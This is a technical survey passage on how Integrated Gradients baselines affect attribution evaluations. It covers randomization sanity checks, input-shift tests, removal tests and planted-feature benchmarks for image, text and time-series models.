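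Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested the role of the distance factor $x - x'$ more directly by removing it. On an Inception network, IG maps without the factor looked random from the third randomized layer onward, while maps with it still showed the object. SSIM was almost twice as high with the factor. They recommend looking at explanations both with and without the factor. If an outline appears only when the factor is present, it comes largely from the input and the baseline, and users shouldn't take it as evidence of what the network learned.

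### Noise can score well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight-randomization test gave different results from removal tests on images. Guided Backpropagation did badly when they randomized the weights. But when they blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image, it was better than IG at identifying regions that affected the network's output.

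Part of the reason is that the randomization test rewards noise. For two matching patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a term that compares their means by

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance of each, and $c$ is a constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero on average, which makes this fraction small. A method that ignores the network and outputs fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks often resemble noise, so this favors methods that rely on them.

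Randomizing the upper layers may also change a network less than researchers assume. If the lower layers don't respond to a feature, the output can't depend on it, so a correct attribution is zero both before and after randomization. Features that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to dominate after randomization. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that weakly active units contribute more to a randomized unit than strongly active ones. The formula gives about 3% for two groups of equal size when one group's activations are at least ten times as large as the other's.

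ResNets preserve even more because their skip connections carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so an accurate explanation should stay similar too.

They conclude that the test can show whether an explanation responds to the weights, but can't rank the methods that do. They also recommend keeping the signs of the scores. Some researchers still use absolute values. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports absolute rank correlations for its image classifier and absolute Pearson correlations, which were higher.

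### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose Smooth MPRT, a version of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) that reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It adds noise to the input 50 times, averages the resulting attributions, and compares these averages as it randomises the layers. It starts with the layer nearest the input so that learned features don't survive at the bottom of the network.

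Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network at once and compares the entropy of the maps before and after, rather than comparing the maps feature by feature. To compute a map's entropy $\xi$, it sorts the scores into bins by size and applies the formula Tan used for class probabilities to the share of scores in each bin. The result is the relative increase in entropy, $(\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}})/\xi_{\text{trained}}$. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to have more disordered explanations, so they treat a larger increase as better.

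Smoothing made gradient-based methods look worse and narrowed the gap between methods slightly. On VGG-16, the largest difference in SSIM fell from about 0.38 to 0.34. Efficient MPRT often ranked the methods very differently from the original test and put Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients. Every method's explanations changed to some degree under randomization, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test.

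Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests for reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They checked whether each test's results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. In a comparison of IG and GradientSHAP on handwritten digits, the original test scored 0.550, Smooth MPRT 0.608 and Efficient MPRT 0.690. The revised tests usually scored higher than the original, but many of the differences were small.

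Efficient MPRT has a weakness on sequences because entropy ignores position. If the trained network's scores are 4, 0, 0, 0 and the random network's are 0, 0, 4, 0, both maps have the same entropy, so the test would show no change even though the only nonzero score has moved to a different time step.

### When a trained and a random network should look alike

The test's result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) trained networks on images of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks despite having failed the original test.

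*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example where even a correct method would fail the random-weights check. The example uses images of handwritten digits with noise scattered through them, and the intensity of the noise encodes the digit. A trained network classified more than 99% of test images correctly, while a network with random weights did no better than guessing. Expected gradients, with the training data as baselines, gave matching attribution maps for both networks.

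The trained network could predict the label from noise scattered over the whole image, so an accurate map for it should be scattered too. A random network's map is scattered for a different reason: its weights don't favor any part of the image. The data was designed to produce this result, so the result doesn't show how often the problem occurs. A similar situation could arise in sensor data if a network detects a fault from a faint vibration that runs through the whole recording.

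If the maps from the trained and randomized networks are similar, that is a reason to investigate. It is strong evidence against the method only if randomizing the weights changed the network's behavior and the trained network should have a distinctive map. Different maps show that the scores depend on the weights, but not that the scores are accurate or that the baseline was a sensible comparison.

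### Results on time series

*Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) ran the layer-by-layer test on time series, using two kinds of convolutional network and six datasets, including engine noise, pedestrian counts and body movements. It compared nine explanation methods by their average SSIM over all stages of randomization.

IG consistently did well, as did plain gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The last two estimate importance by altering the input and observing how the output changes. Guided Backpropagation did badly, as it had on images. IG's good result contrasts with the high SSIM that Adebayo and colleagues found for it on photographs, possibly because these series have fewer blank stretches that score zero in both networks.

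Noise may account for some of the good results. LIME and plain gradients were also among the methods whose scores changed most when Löffler and colleagues slightly disturbed the input. LIME and Kernel SHAP gave inconsistent maps for recordings of the same class. Such instability lowers SSIM even if it has little to do with the learned weights.

IG did poorly on another check, which compares the map for the class the network considers most likely with the map for the least likely one. The two maps should differ, but IG's were similar on all the datasets. Löffler and colleagues suggest that the user-defined baseline may be responsible. The distance factor can't fully explain this if the scores keep their signs. Write $g_i$ and $h_i$ for feature $i$'s average gradients for the two classes. Cosine similarity, which they suggest for this comparison, has the same sign as

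$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2 g_i h_i.$$

The squared distance is never negative, so it can give some readings more weight but can't make opposite gradients look alike. For the signed maps to be similar, the gradients must mostly agree where the distances are large. The baseline could still contribute to that agreement, because it determines where IG evaluates the gradients. Running the check with several baselines would help to separate these effects, but the study mainly compares methods.

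### Results on text

Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated their experiment on BERT, fine-tuned to classify movie reviews. As soon as they randomized the first layer, IG's token scores looked arbitrary, both with and without the factor $x - x'$. The median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero. Training on shuffled labels also produced clearly different scores.

They attribute this to adding up the scores for a token's embedding dimensions. A pixel's large distance from the baseline shows up directly in an image's map, but the hundreds of positive and negative scores for one token partly cancel when added, so the pattern of distances largely disappears.

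However, the cancellation isn't complete. If the gradients are independent random numbers with the same spread, the typical size of a token's score is proportional to its distance from the baseline. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "great" at (4, 4) is 5.7 from the zero baseline and "good" at (3, 2) is 3.6, so a random network would tend to give "great" a score of larger magnitude but random sign. If the baseline keeps special tokens unchanged, they score zero in both networks, which could raise the rank correlation just as an appliance's idle moments do.

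The contrast between images and text also depends on the measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text in their main comparison. With signed rank correlation, the median was near zero for both, which the symmetry of random weights would produce anyway. The correlations varied more for text, so some random networks produced attributions closer to the trained network's than the median suggests.

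### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the opposite requirement, that scores should stay the same if the network's behavior does. They add a constant $m$ to every input and correct the network so that its predictions don't change. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant called the bias. Replacing $b$ with $b - w \cdot m$ cancels the shift:

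$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Everything after this step is the same, so the new network $F_2$ satisfies $F_2(x + m) = F_1(x)$ for every $x$, and its gradient at $x + m$ equals the gradient of $F_1$ at $x$.

Suppose the user shifts the baseline as well, from $x'$ to $x' + m$. The distance is $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$, as before. Every point on the path also moves by $m$, where $F_2$ has the same gradients that $F_1$ had on the original path. Writing $\mathrm{IG}(F, x, x')$ for the scores of model $F$, we get

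$$\mathrm{IG}(F_2,\, x + m,\, x' + m) = \mathrm{IG}(F_1,\, x,\, x').$$

If the baseline stays at $x'$, we can write it as $(x' - m) + m$ and apply the same result:

$$\mathrm{IG}(F_2,\, x + m,\, x') = \mathrm{IG}(F_1,\, x,\, x' - m).$$

Keeping the baseline fixed therefore has the same effect as moving it by $-m$ in the original data.

Kindermans and colleagues took images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and shifted the values by −1. With each dataset's darkest pixel value as the baseline, IG gave identical maps for the two networks, one for the original data and one for the shifted data. With a baseline of zeros, the maps differed because zero means black in the original data and white in the shifted data.

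The shift can also differ from pixel to pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image, both IG baselines failed, since a uniform baseline can't match a pattern. They also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. They point out that a person would notice the cat but might not notice a similar distortion in audio or text.

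"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" treats attributions that change when the inputs are shifted as a reliability problem for attribution methods. For IG, failing this test shows that the baseline wasn't shifted with the data, as in the earlier example of entering zero again after converting Celsius to kelvin. The user can fix this without changing the method.

### A sensor with an offset

For example, if a sensor reads 5 units too high, the series 12, 8, 12, 8 becomes 17, 13, 17, 13. The original model outputs the average squared reading, which is 104 for the first series. The corrected model subtracts 5 from each reading before squaring, so it also outputs 104 for the shifted series.

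| Recorded series | Baseline | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, 12, 8 | 0 throughout | 36, 16, 36, 16 | 104 |
| 17, 13, 17, 13 | 5 throughout | 36, 16, 36, 16 | 104 |
| 17, 13, 17, 13 | 0 throughout | 29.75, 9.75, 29.75, 9.75 | 79 |
| 12, 8, 17, 13 | 0 throughout | 36, 16, 29.75, 9.75 | 91.5 |

In the third row, the zero baseline stands for a true reading of −5, which may be physically impossible. In the last row, a time-series version of the checkerboard, the offset affects only the second half of every recording, and the model corrects for it there. The two peaks have the same true height and contribute equally to the output, but IG attributes more of the output to the first.

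Some baselines shift with the inputs if the user recomputes them from the shifted data. Adding the same offset everywhere shifts the dataset's minimum value by that amount, and it does the same to a blurred copy of the input if the blur doesn't fill in zeros at the ends. When the offset varies over time, these two baselines don't reliably shift to match it. The training average at each time step still matches, as do the training series used as baselines in expected gradients, because every series contains the same offset.

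A poor baseline can still pass this test. The sensor averages that Franz and colleagues used as the baseline for the wing would shift with any constant offset in a sensor, but those averages contained much of the evidence of damage.

The same reasoning applies to language models that add a position vector to each token's embedding. Adding a constant vector $m$ to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves their sums unchanged, so the model's output stays the same. If a user attributes the output to the token embeddings alone, a zero baseline can give different scores for the two versions of the model. A mask or padding token baseline would give both versions the same scores, because its embedding also shifts by $m$.

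## Can accuracy tests tell which baseline is better?

Randomization tests can show that attributions depend on a network's weights, but not that the attributions are right. Researchers use accuracy tests to check whether they are. A removal test deletes the features with the highest attributions and measures how much the network's output changes. A planted-feature test uses data built so that researchers know in advance which features matter. Most of the baseline comparisons in earlier sections come from removal tests.

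### The replacement value is also a baseline

A network can't run with a reading missing, so a removal test has to replace the reading with another value. The test's designer therefore has to choose a value to represent an absent feature, which is the same choice as picking a baseline for IG.

Suppose a linear model outputs $F(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$ and the input is $(10, 4)$, so the output is 18. The training averages are 9 and 1. From a zero baseline, the IG scores are 10 and 8, so $x_1$ ranks first. From the average baseline, they are 1 and 6, so $x_2$ ranks first. A common removal test replaces the features in ranked order and adds up the outputs after each replacement. A lower sum is better because it means the output fell quickly.

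| Replacement value | Outputs when $x_1$ goes first | Outputs when $x_2$ goes first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8, 0 (sum 8) | 10, 0 (sum 10) | $x_1$ first, as from the zero baseline |
| Average | 17, 11 (sum 28) | 12, 11 (sum 23) | $x_2$ first, as from the average baseline |

In every linear model, each baseline gives the best result on the test that uses its own values as replacements. Replacing feature $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the feature's IG score from the baseline $r$. The output falls fastest when the largest drops come first, so no ranking can beat the one from $r$. In a neural network, the effect of one replacement depends on the others, so the IG scores match the drops less closely, but the same bias can appear.

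*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* contains a likely example. It ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs using several baselines, with 500 samples for each. It then replaced the top-ranked pixels with either a mean value or their blurred versions, and tracked the network's raw score for the correct class. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well, but mainly when the test also blurred the pixels, using the same blur width.

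Some of that agreement is automatic, because a pixel that blurring barely changes gets a small attribution with a blurred baseline, and blurring it in the test also has little effect. The article raises the question of whether a uniform noise baseline would do even better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, but leaves the experiment to others.

It also tried removing a whole box around each attribution map's center of mass, because a single pixel's neighbors reveal much of its original value. All the baselines then performed similarly, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. The center of mass of random noise is near the middle of the image, where the objects in these photographs usually are.

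Removing pixels also creates images unlike the training data, so the output may fall because the image looks strange rather than because the pixels mattered. One remedy is to remove the pixels from the training images too, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy it loses. But suppose two features carry the same information and the original network used only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first feature highest, but when that feature is removed, the retrained network can use the second. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the correct attribution scores badly.

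### How much the replacement value changes the ranking

*Back to the Baseline* measured this dependence for image classifiers. The researchers scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 network with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the test with 11 choices of replacement values, including zeros, two kinds of noise, average and median colors, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies.

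They used two tests, Deletion and Insertion. Deletion replaces the top-ranked pixels first and adds up the class scores along the way, as in the example above. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a higher sum is better. The ranking of methods by Deletion changed greatly with the replacement value. The ranking by Insertion was much more stable for ResNet50, though less so for a vision transformer.

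Insertion's stability is only partly reassuring, because on average about 80% of its score came from images that were far out of distribution. Most of the Deletion score came from images closer to the training data. The researchers measured this by comparing the network's internal representation of each altered image with that of the nearest training image. Because Insertion relies so heavily on unusual images, it may reward methods for making a very strange image recognizable quickly rather than for identifying what the network used in the original.

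Subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score doesn't solve the problem. The ranking of 12 methods by this difference still changed depending on which of 10 replacement values was used. The DiffID scores from the Spectral IG paper, which made a blurred baseline look almost twice as good as a black one, are also Insertion scores minus Deletion scores.

The paper also shows that the contradiction arises even in a linear model. If the test replaces features with zeros, the best possible ranking orders them by $w_ix_i$. IG with a zero baseline, the gradient times the input, and two methods that hide parts of the input all produce this order. If the test instead adds random noise to the features, the best ranking depends only on the weights $w_i$.

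The published proof for noise contains a sign error, however. Its conclusion is that plain gradients, which rank the largest weight first, are optimal when the noise lies between 0 and 1. Such noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average. In the model $3x_1 + x_2$, adding it to $x_1$ therefore raises the output by 1.5 on average, while adding it to $x_2$ raises the output by only 0.5, so starting with $x_1$ gives the worst Deletion score. The proof's conclusion would be correct for noise between −1 and 0. The broader point still holds, because the best order depends on $w_ix_i$ in one test and on $w_i$ alone in the other.

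### A trade-off and a proposed replacement

*Back to the Baseline* says a replacement value should remove the information in the pixels and keep the image close to the training distribution. The researchers measured how much information was removed by how far the network's raw class scores fell. None of the standard choices did well on both requirements, and those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training distribution. Many didn't remove the information completely, since the network confidently assigned a class to images made up only of replacement values.

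A generative model can fill a gap realistically, but it may put back what the test was meant to remove. The paper's example is a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the scene is snowy. The classifier's output barely changes, so an attribution that correctly credits the snow looks wrong. Carrying the last value forward has the same problem in time series, because it replaces a steady heart rate of 130 with 130.

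The researchers conclude that the replacement should depend on the network but not on the image being explained. They construct it as follows:

1. Compute the average strength $r$ of each spatial frequency over the dataset.
2. Build an image with those strengths and some set of phases $\varphi$, which determine where the waves line up.
3. Run the image through the network as far as the last hidden layer.
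4. Adjust the phases to bring that layer's values as close to zero as possible.

In symbols, the phases are

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the frequencies back into an image and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its last hidden layer. If the search succeeds, the final layer receives only zeros and outputs its biases, the constants it adds for each class. Keeping the average frequency strengths makes the image more natural. The same image then supplies the replacement pixels for every photograph.

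This replacement offered a better trade-off than the standard ones because it removed information effectively while keeping the images closer to the training data. But the optimizer may not find the best solution, and zeros in the last layer give a neutral prediction only if the biases are similar across classes.

A better trade-off also doesn't remove the circularity. In a linear model, a test that used this image for its replacements would favor IG with the same image as its baseline. The test is useful for comparing baselines only if there is an independent reason to think the image represents absence correctly.

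### Removal tests on time series

Time-series studies often use the same value as the baseline and as the replacement for removed readings. Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) compared 12 attribution methods on six datasets in *Time to Focus*. They standardized the data, used a series of zeros as the baseline and also set removed readings to zero. In one test, they started from all zeros and restored the top-ranked readings until 90% of the network's predictions matched the originals. With IG's ranking, this took 11% of the readings on a heartbeat dataset and 70% on an engine-recording dataset.

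Matching values didn't guarantee IG a good result. On brain recordings, IG needed 63% of the readings, while Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomization tests on images, needed only 2%. The network's F1 score on the full test set was 0.60, so this result may have more to do with how a weak classifier reacts to partly empty recordings than with the attribution methods.

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) varied the replacement value while keeping the networks and attributions fixed. They replaced up to half of each series, once starting with the highest-ranked readings and once with the lowest-ranked. Their degradation score is the average gap between the class probabilities in the two runs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the lowest-ranked readings mattered more than the highest-ranked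 ones.

The table compares IG with its relative GradSHAP, using a ResNet on Wafer, a set of sensor recordings from semiconductor manufacturing.

| Replacement value | IG | GradSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the latest readings | 0.198 | 0.172 |
| Zero | 0.064 | 0.050 |
| Uniform noise | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.105 | 0.084 |

IG looks good, and slightly better than GradSHAP, when the replacement values are local averages. With Gaussian noise instead, the same IG scores look worse than a random ranking, and GradSHAP is clearly ahead. Jang and colleagues' test of TIMING also reversed the order of these two methods, but by much smaller margins.

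The results also depended on the class. Baer and colleagues computed an adjusted score by subtracting half the difference between the two class scores from the ordinary score. When the classes are equally common, the adjusted score equals the lower class score. For IG and an InceptionTime network on the engine recordings, the ordinary score with zero replacement was 0.173 and the adjusted score was 0.000. The score was therefore about 0.35 for one class and about zero for the other.

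The researchers explain that a network can associate a replacement value with one of its classes. Suppose a fault detector labels a flat line "no fault". Replacing readings with zeros makes a faulty recording look healthier, so its fault probability can fall. A healthy recording only becomes flatter, and its label stays the same whichever readings the test removes. No attribution method can do well on the healthy class, so a dataset's average score depends on how many healthy recordings it contains.

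With a zero baseline, the model's output also barely changes between the baseline and an input it confidently classifies as "no fault", so IG has almost no difference to attribute to the input's features. A low removal score for that class could therefore come from the baseline, the replacement value or both.

### Planting words that decide the label

A planted-feature test avoids replacement values altogether. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* used it to compare eight IG settings: a zero or token baseline, 100 or 1,000 steps, and the model's probability or its raw score (the logit) as the output to explain. The researchers took short movie reviews (SST2), long movie reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. They then added artificial examples, which made each dataset 20% larger, and inserted new words that determined the label in one of three ways:

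- A single word gives the label.
- A word gives the label only if a second special word also appears.
- Two words give the label through their order.

They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, on the resulting data. Precision is the share of the highest-scoring words that were planted, counting the top word in the single-word case and the top two in the others. The token baseline was the mask token for BERT and the unknown token for the LSTM. The table averages the published precision over the three kinds of shortcut and uses the 1,000-step results where the number of steps made a visible difference.

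| Model | Output explained | Baseline | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Logit | Zero | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| LSTM | Logit | Unknown token | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | Probability | Zero | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| LSTM | Probability | Unknown token | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| BERT | Logit | Zero | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| BERT | Logit | Mask token | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| BERT | Probability | Zero | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
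| BERT | Probability | Mask token | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

The number of steps mattered least. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed the LSTM results by at most 3%. It helped BERT noticeably only when the mask baseline was combined with probabilities and the shortcut that needs a second word.

For BERT, the baseline and the output mattered about equally, and they have to be considered together. With logits, replacing zeros with masks raised the average precision over all nine combinations from 0.44 to 0.65. With probabilities, the same change raised it only to 0.46. A third baseline, the padding token, gave 0.36 with logits, so the baseline had the widest range of results of any setting. For the LSTM, the zero and unknown-token averages were close, at 0.88 and 0.84 with logits.

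Probabilities may do worse because they saturate near 0 and 1 while the logit is still changing.

With a zero baseline, IG for BERT had exactly the same precision as multiplying the gradient by the input in all nine combinations, so following the path from zero did not improve precision over a single gradient calculation. BERT normalizes its token vectors before the first layer, which may cancel much of the shrinking along the path, as in the LLaMA models discussed earlier.

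On BERT, ranking words by the length of their gradient vectors, which requires no baseline, gave a precision of 0.87 to 1.00 in every combination, far above the best IG setting. On the LSTM, the same method scored about 0.5 in most combinations, well below IG. A planted-word test on one network is therefore a poor guide to another. The published figures also come from a single training run of each model.

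These results agree with Enguehard's finding that masks are a better baseline than padding for BERT-style classifiers. That agreement is useful because the planted-word test doesn't delete anything. But the test measures only whether the right words rank highest. When two words jointly determine the label, as in the product $x_1x_2$, IG can divide the credit between them differently for different baselines and still get perfect precision.

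### Planting features in time series

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 synthetic datasets for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* by combining ten layouts with seven kinds of background signal. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps. In the basic design, they add 1 to every reading inside a box of channels and time steps for one class and subtract 1 for the other. The box covers more than 35% of the readings in the easier versions and less than 10% in the harder ones, and in some layouts it moves from series to series. Some other layouts imitate rare events by making under 5% of the readings informative, and others use the position of the box to encode the class.

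The comparison covered ten attribution methods, including IG, on two kinds of LSTM, a convolutional network designed for time series, and a transformer. The reported results cover only networks with more than 95% accuracy. Precision is the share of the credit on high-scoring readings that falls inside the box, and recall is the share of the credit inside the box that belongs to high-scoring readings.

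The network's architecture affected both measures more than the attribution method did, and no method was clearly best. As was common, IG's maps often highlighted the right time steps but failed to pick out the right channels within them, giving nearly every channel a high score. Results for the ordinary LSTM were hard to tell apart from a random ranking.

Distance from the baseline can't explain this pattern by itself. With Gaussian background noise and a zero baseline, an irrelevant reading is on average 0.8 from the baseline at every time step. Its score should rise at important moments only if its gradient does. Ismail and colleagues say the exact mechanism is an open question. They did not compare baselines, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a different baseline would separate the channels better.

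They did find that the network and the arrangement of the data matter. Attributions picked out the right cells when an image classifier processed the whole table as a picture, and they were also clearer when the researchers rearranged a series into a single channel. For ordinary multichannel series, they propose scoring time and channels separately:

1. Set all the channels at one time step to zero and measure how much the attribution map changes.
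2. Repeat this for every time step and keep those with large changes.
3. Do the same for each channel, within the time steps that remain.
4. Multiply the time score by the channel score.

On one layout with a moving box, this method raised the area under the precision–recall curve for plain gradients from 0.225 to 0.335. It requires many more gradient calculations, and because it masks inputs with zeros, it again assumes that zero represents a missing input.

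The benchmark also includes a removal test. Its data are synthetic, so the test can replace readings with fresh draws from the background signal, which keeps the values realistic. Even so, the methods that made accuracy fall fastest had the lowest precision and recall in most cases. A steep fall in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the planted readings.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict in a newer benchmark. Each series is 150 steps of noise with one planted pattern: a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a trend. Both classes contain the same kind of pattern, but it is either larger or longer in class 1. The researchers used two networks to test IG, plain gradients and a method that hides parts of the series.

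The planted-feature scores were higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal scores were higher for class 0 in six. Within each dataset and class, the correlation between the two scores was at most 0.291 and sometimes negative. For IG with InceptionTime on pulses of different heights, the planted-feature score (0 is random, 1 is perfect) was 0.264 for the smaller pulse and 0.572 for the larger one. Reporting only the average would hide this difference.

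Researchers have mostly built such datasets from scratch for each paper. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a Python package that generates series with one or more channels, records where each planted pattern lies and computes several measures of how well attributions locate it. Researchers could use it to hold a network fixed and change only the IG baseline, which these time-series benchmarks don't do.

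### Does the network use what the researchers planted?

An attribution describes the network rather than the data, so if the network doesn't use a planted feature, a correct attribution should give that feature no credit. The test will still count this as a mistake. Jang and colleagues raised this objection when TIMING did poorly on planted features.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* has the strongest safeguards. Its networks were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts where the planted words decided the label. Networks trained only on the original texts were 50% accurate on the same test, so nothing else in the test texts predicted the label. For the two-word shortcuts, the researchers scattered single special words through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one word alone would not reliably predict the label. As a further check, they inserted shortcuts that contradicted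 the original label and got very similar results.

High accuracy is weaker evidence that a network uses the whole planted feature when that feature is repetitive. In the basic design by Ismail and colleagues, a box covering 35% of the table contains 875 readings. With independent Gaussian noise, the average of $n$ readings from the box has the correct sign with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For three readings, this is 95.8%. A network could therefore pass the 95% requirement using only three readings, and an accurate attribution would then give the other 872 no credit. The benchmark's recall wouldn't penalize this, because it weights readings by their scores, but a recall that counted readings would be close to zero. Real networks probably use many more readings, but accuracy alone can't show how many.

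A network may also use a different part of the pattern than the researchers expect. Planted-feature scores for raised levels were relatively low, and Baer and colleagues think this is likely because attributions are concentrated where the level changes, while the test treats the whole window as important. But a network can measure how long a raised level lasts from its two edges alone, so such an attribution could describe the network accurately. Low precision is also ambiguous if the network recognizes class 0 partly by the absence of a large pulse elsewhere in the series.

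Researchers can test whether a model relies on a planted feature by changing only that feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* did this for handwritten digits by adding a patch in the top left corner whose brightness encoded the digit. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients, with training images as baselines, highlighted the patch. A simple edge detector produced a map of the digit that looked more convincing but was wrong.

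The same design can expose a bad baseline. The patch's brightness was $255 \times y/9$ for the digit $y$, so it was black for a 0. With a black baseline, IG always gives that patch a score of zero, even if the network uses it to recognize the digit. Using training images as baselines avoids this, because the patch is brighter in images of every other digit. Averaging over all ten digits could easily hide the failure, since it affects only one of them.
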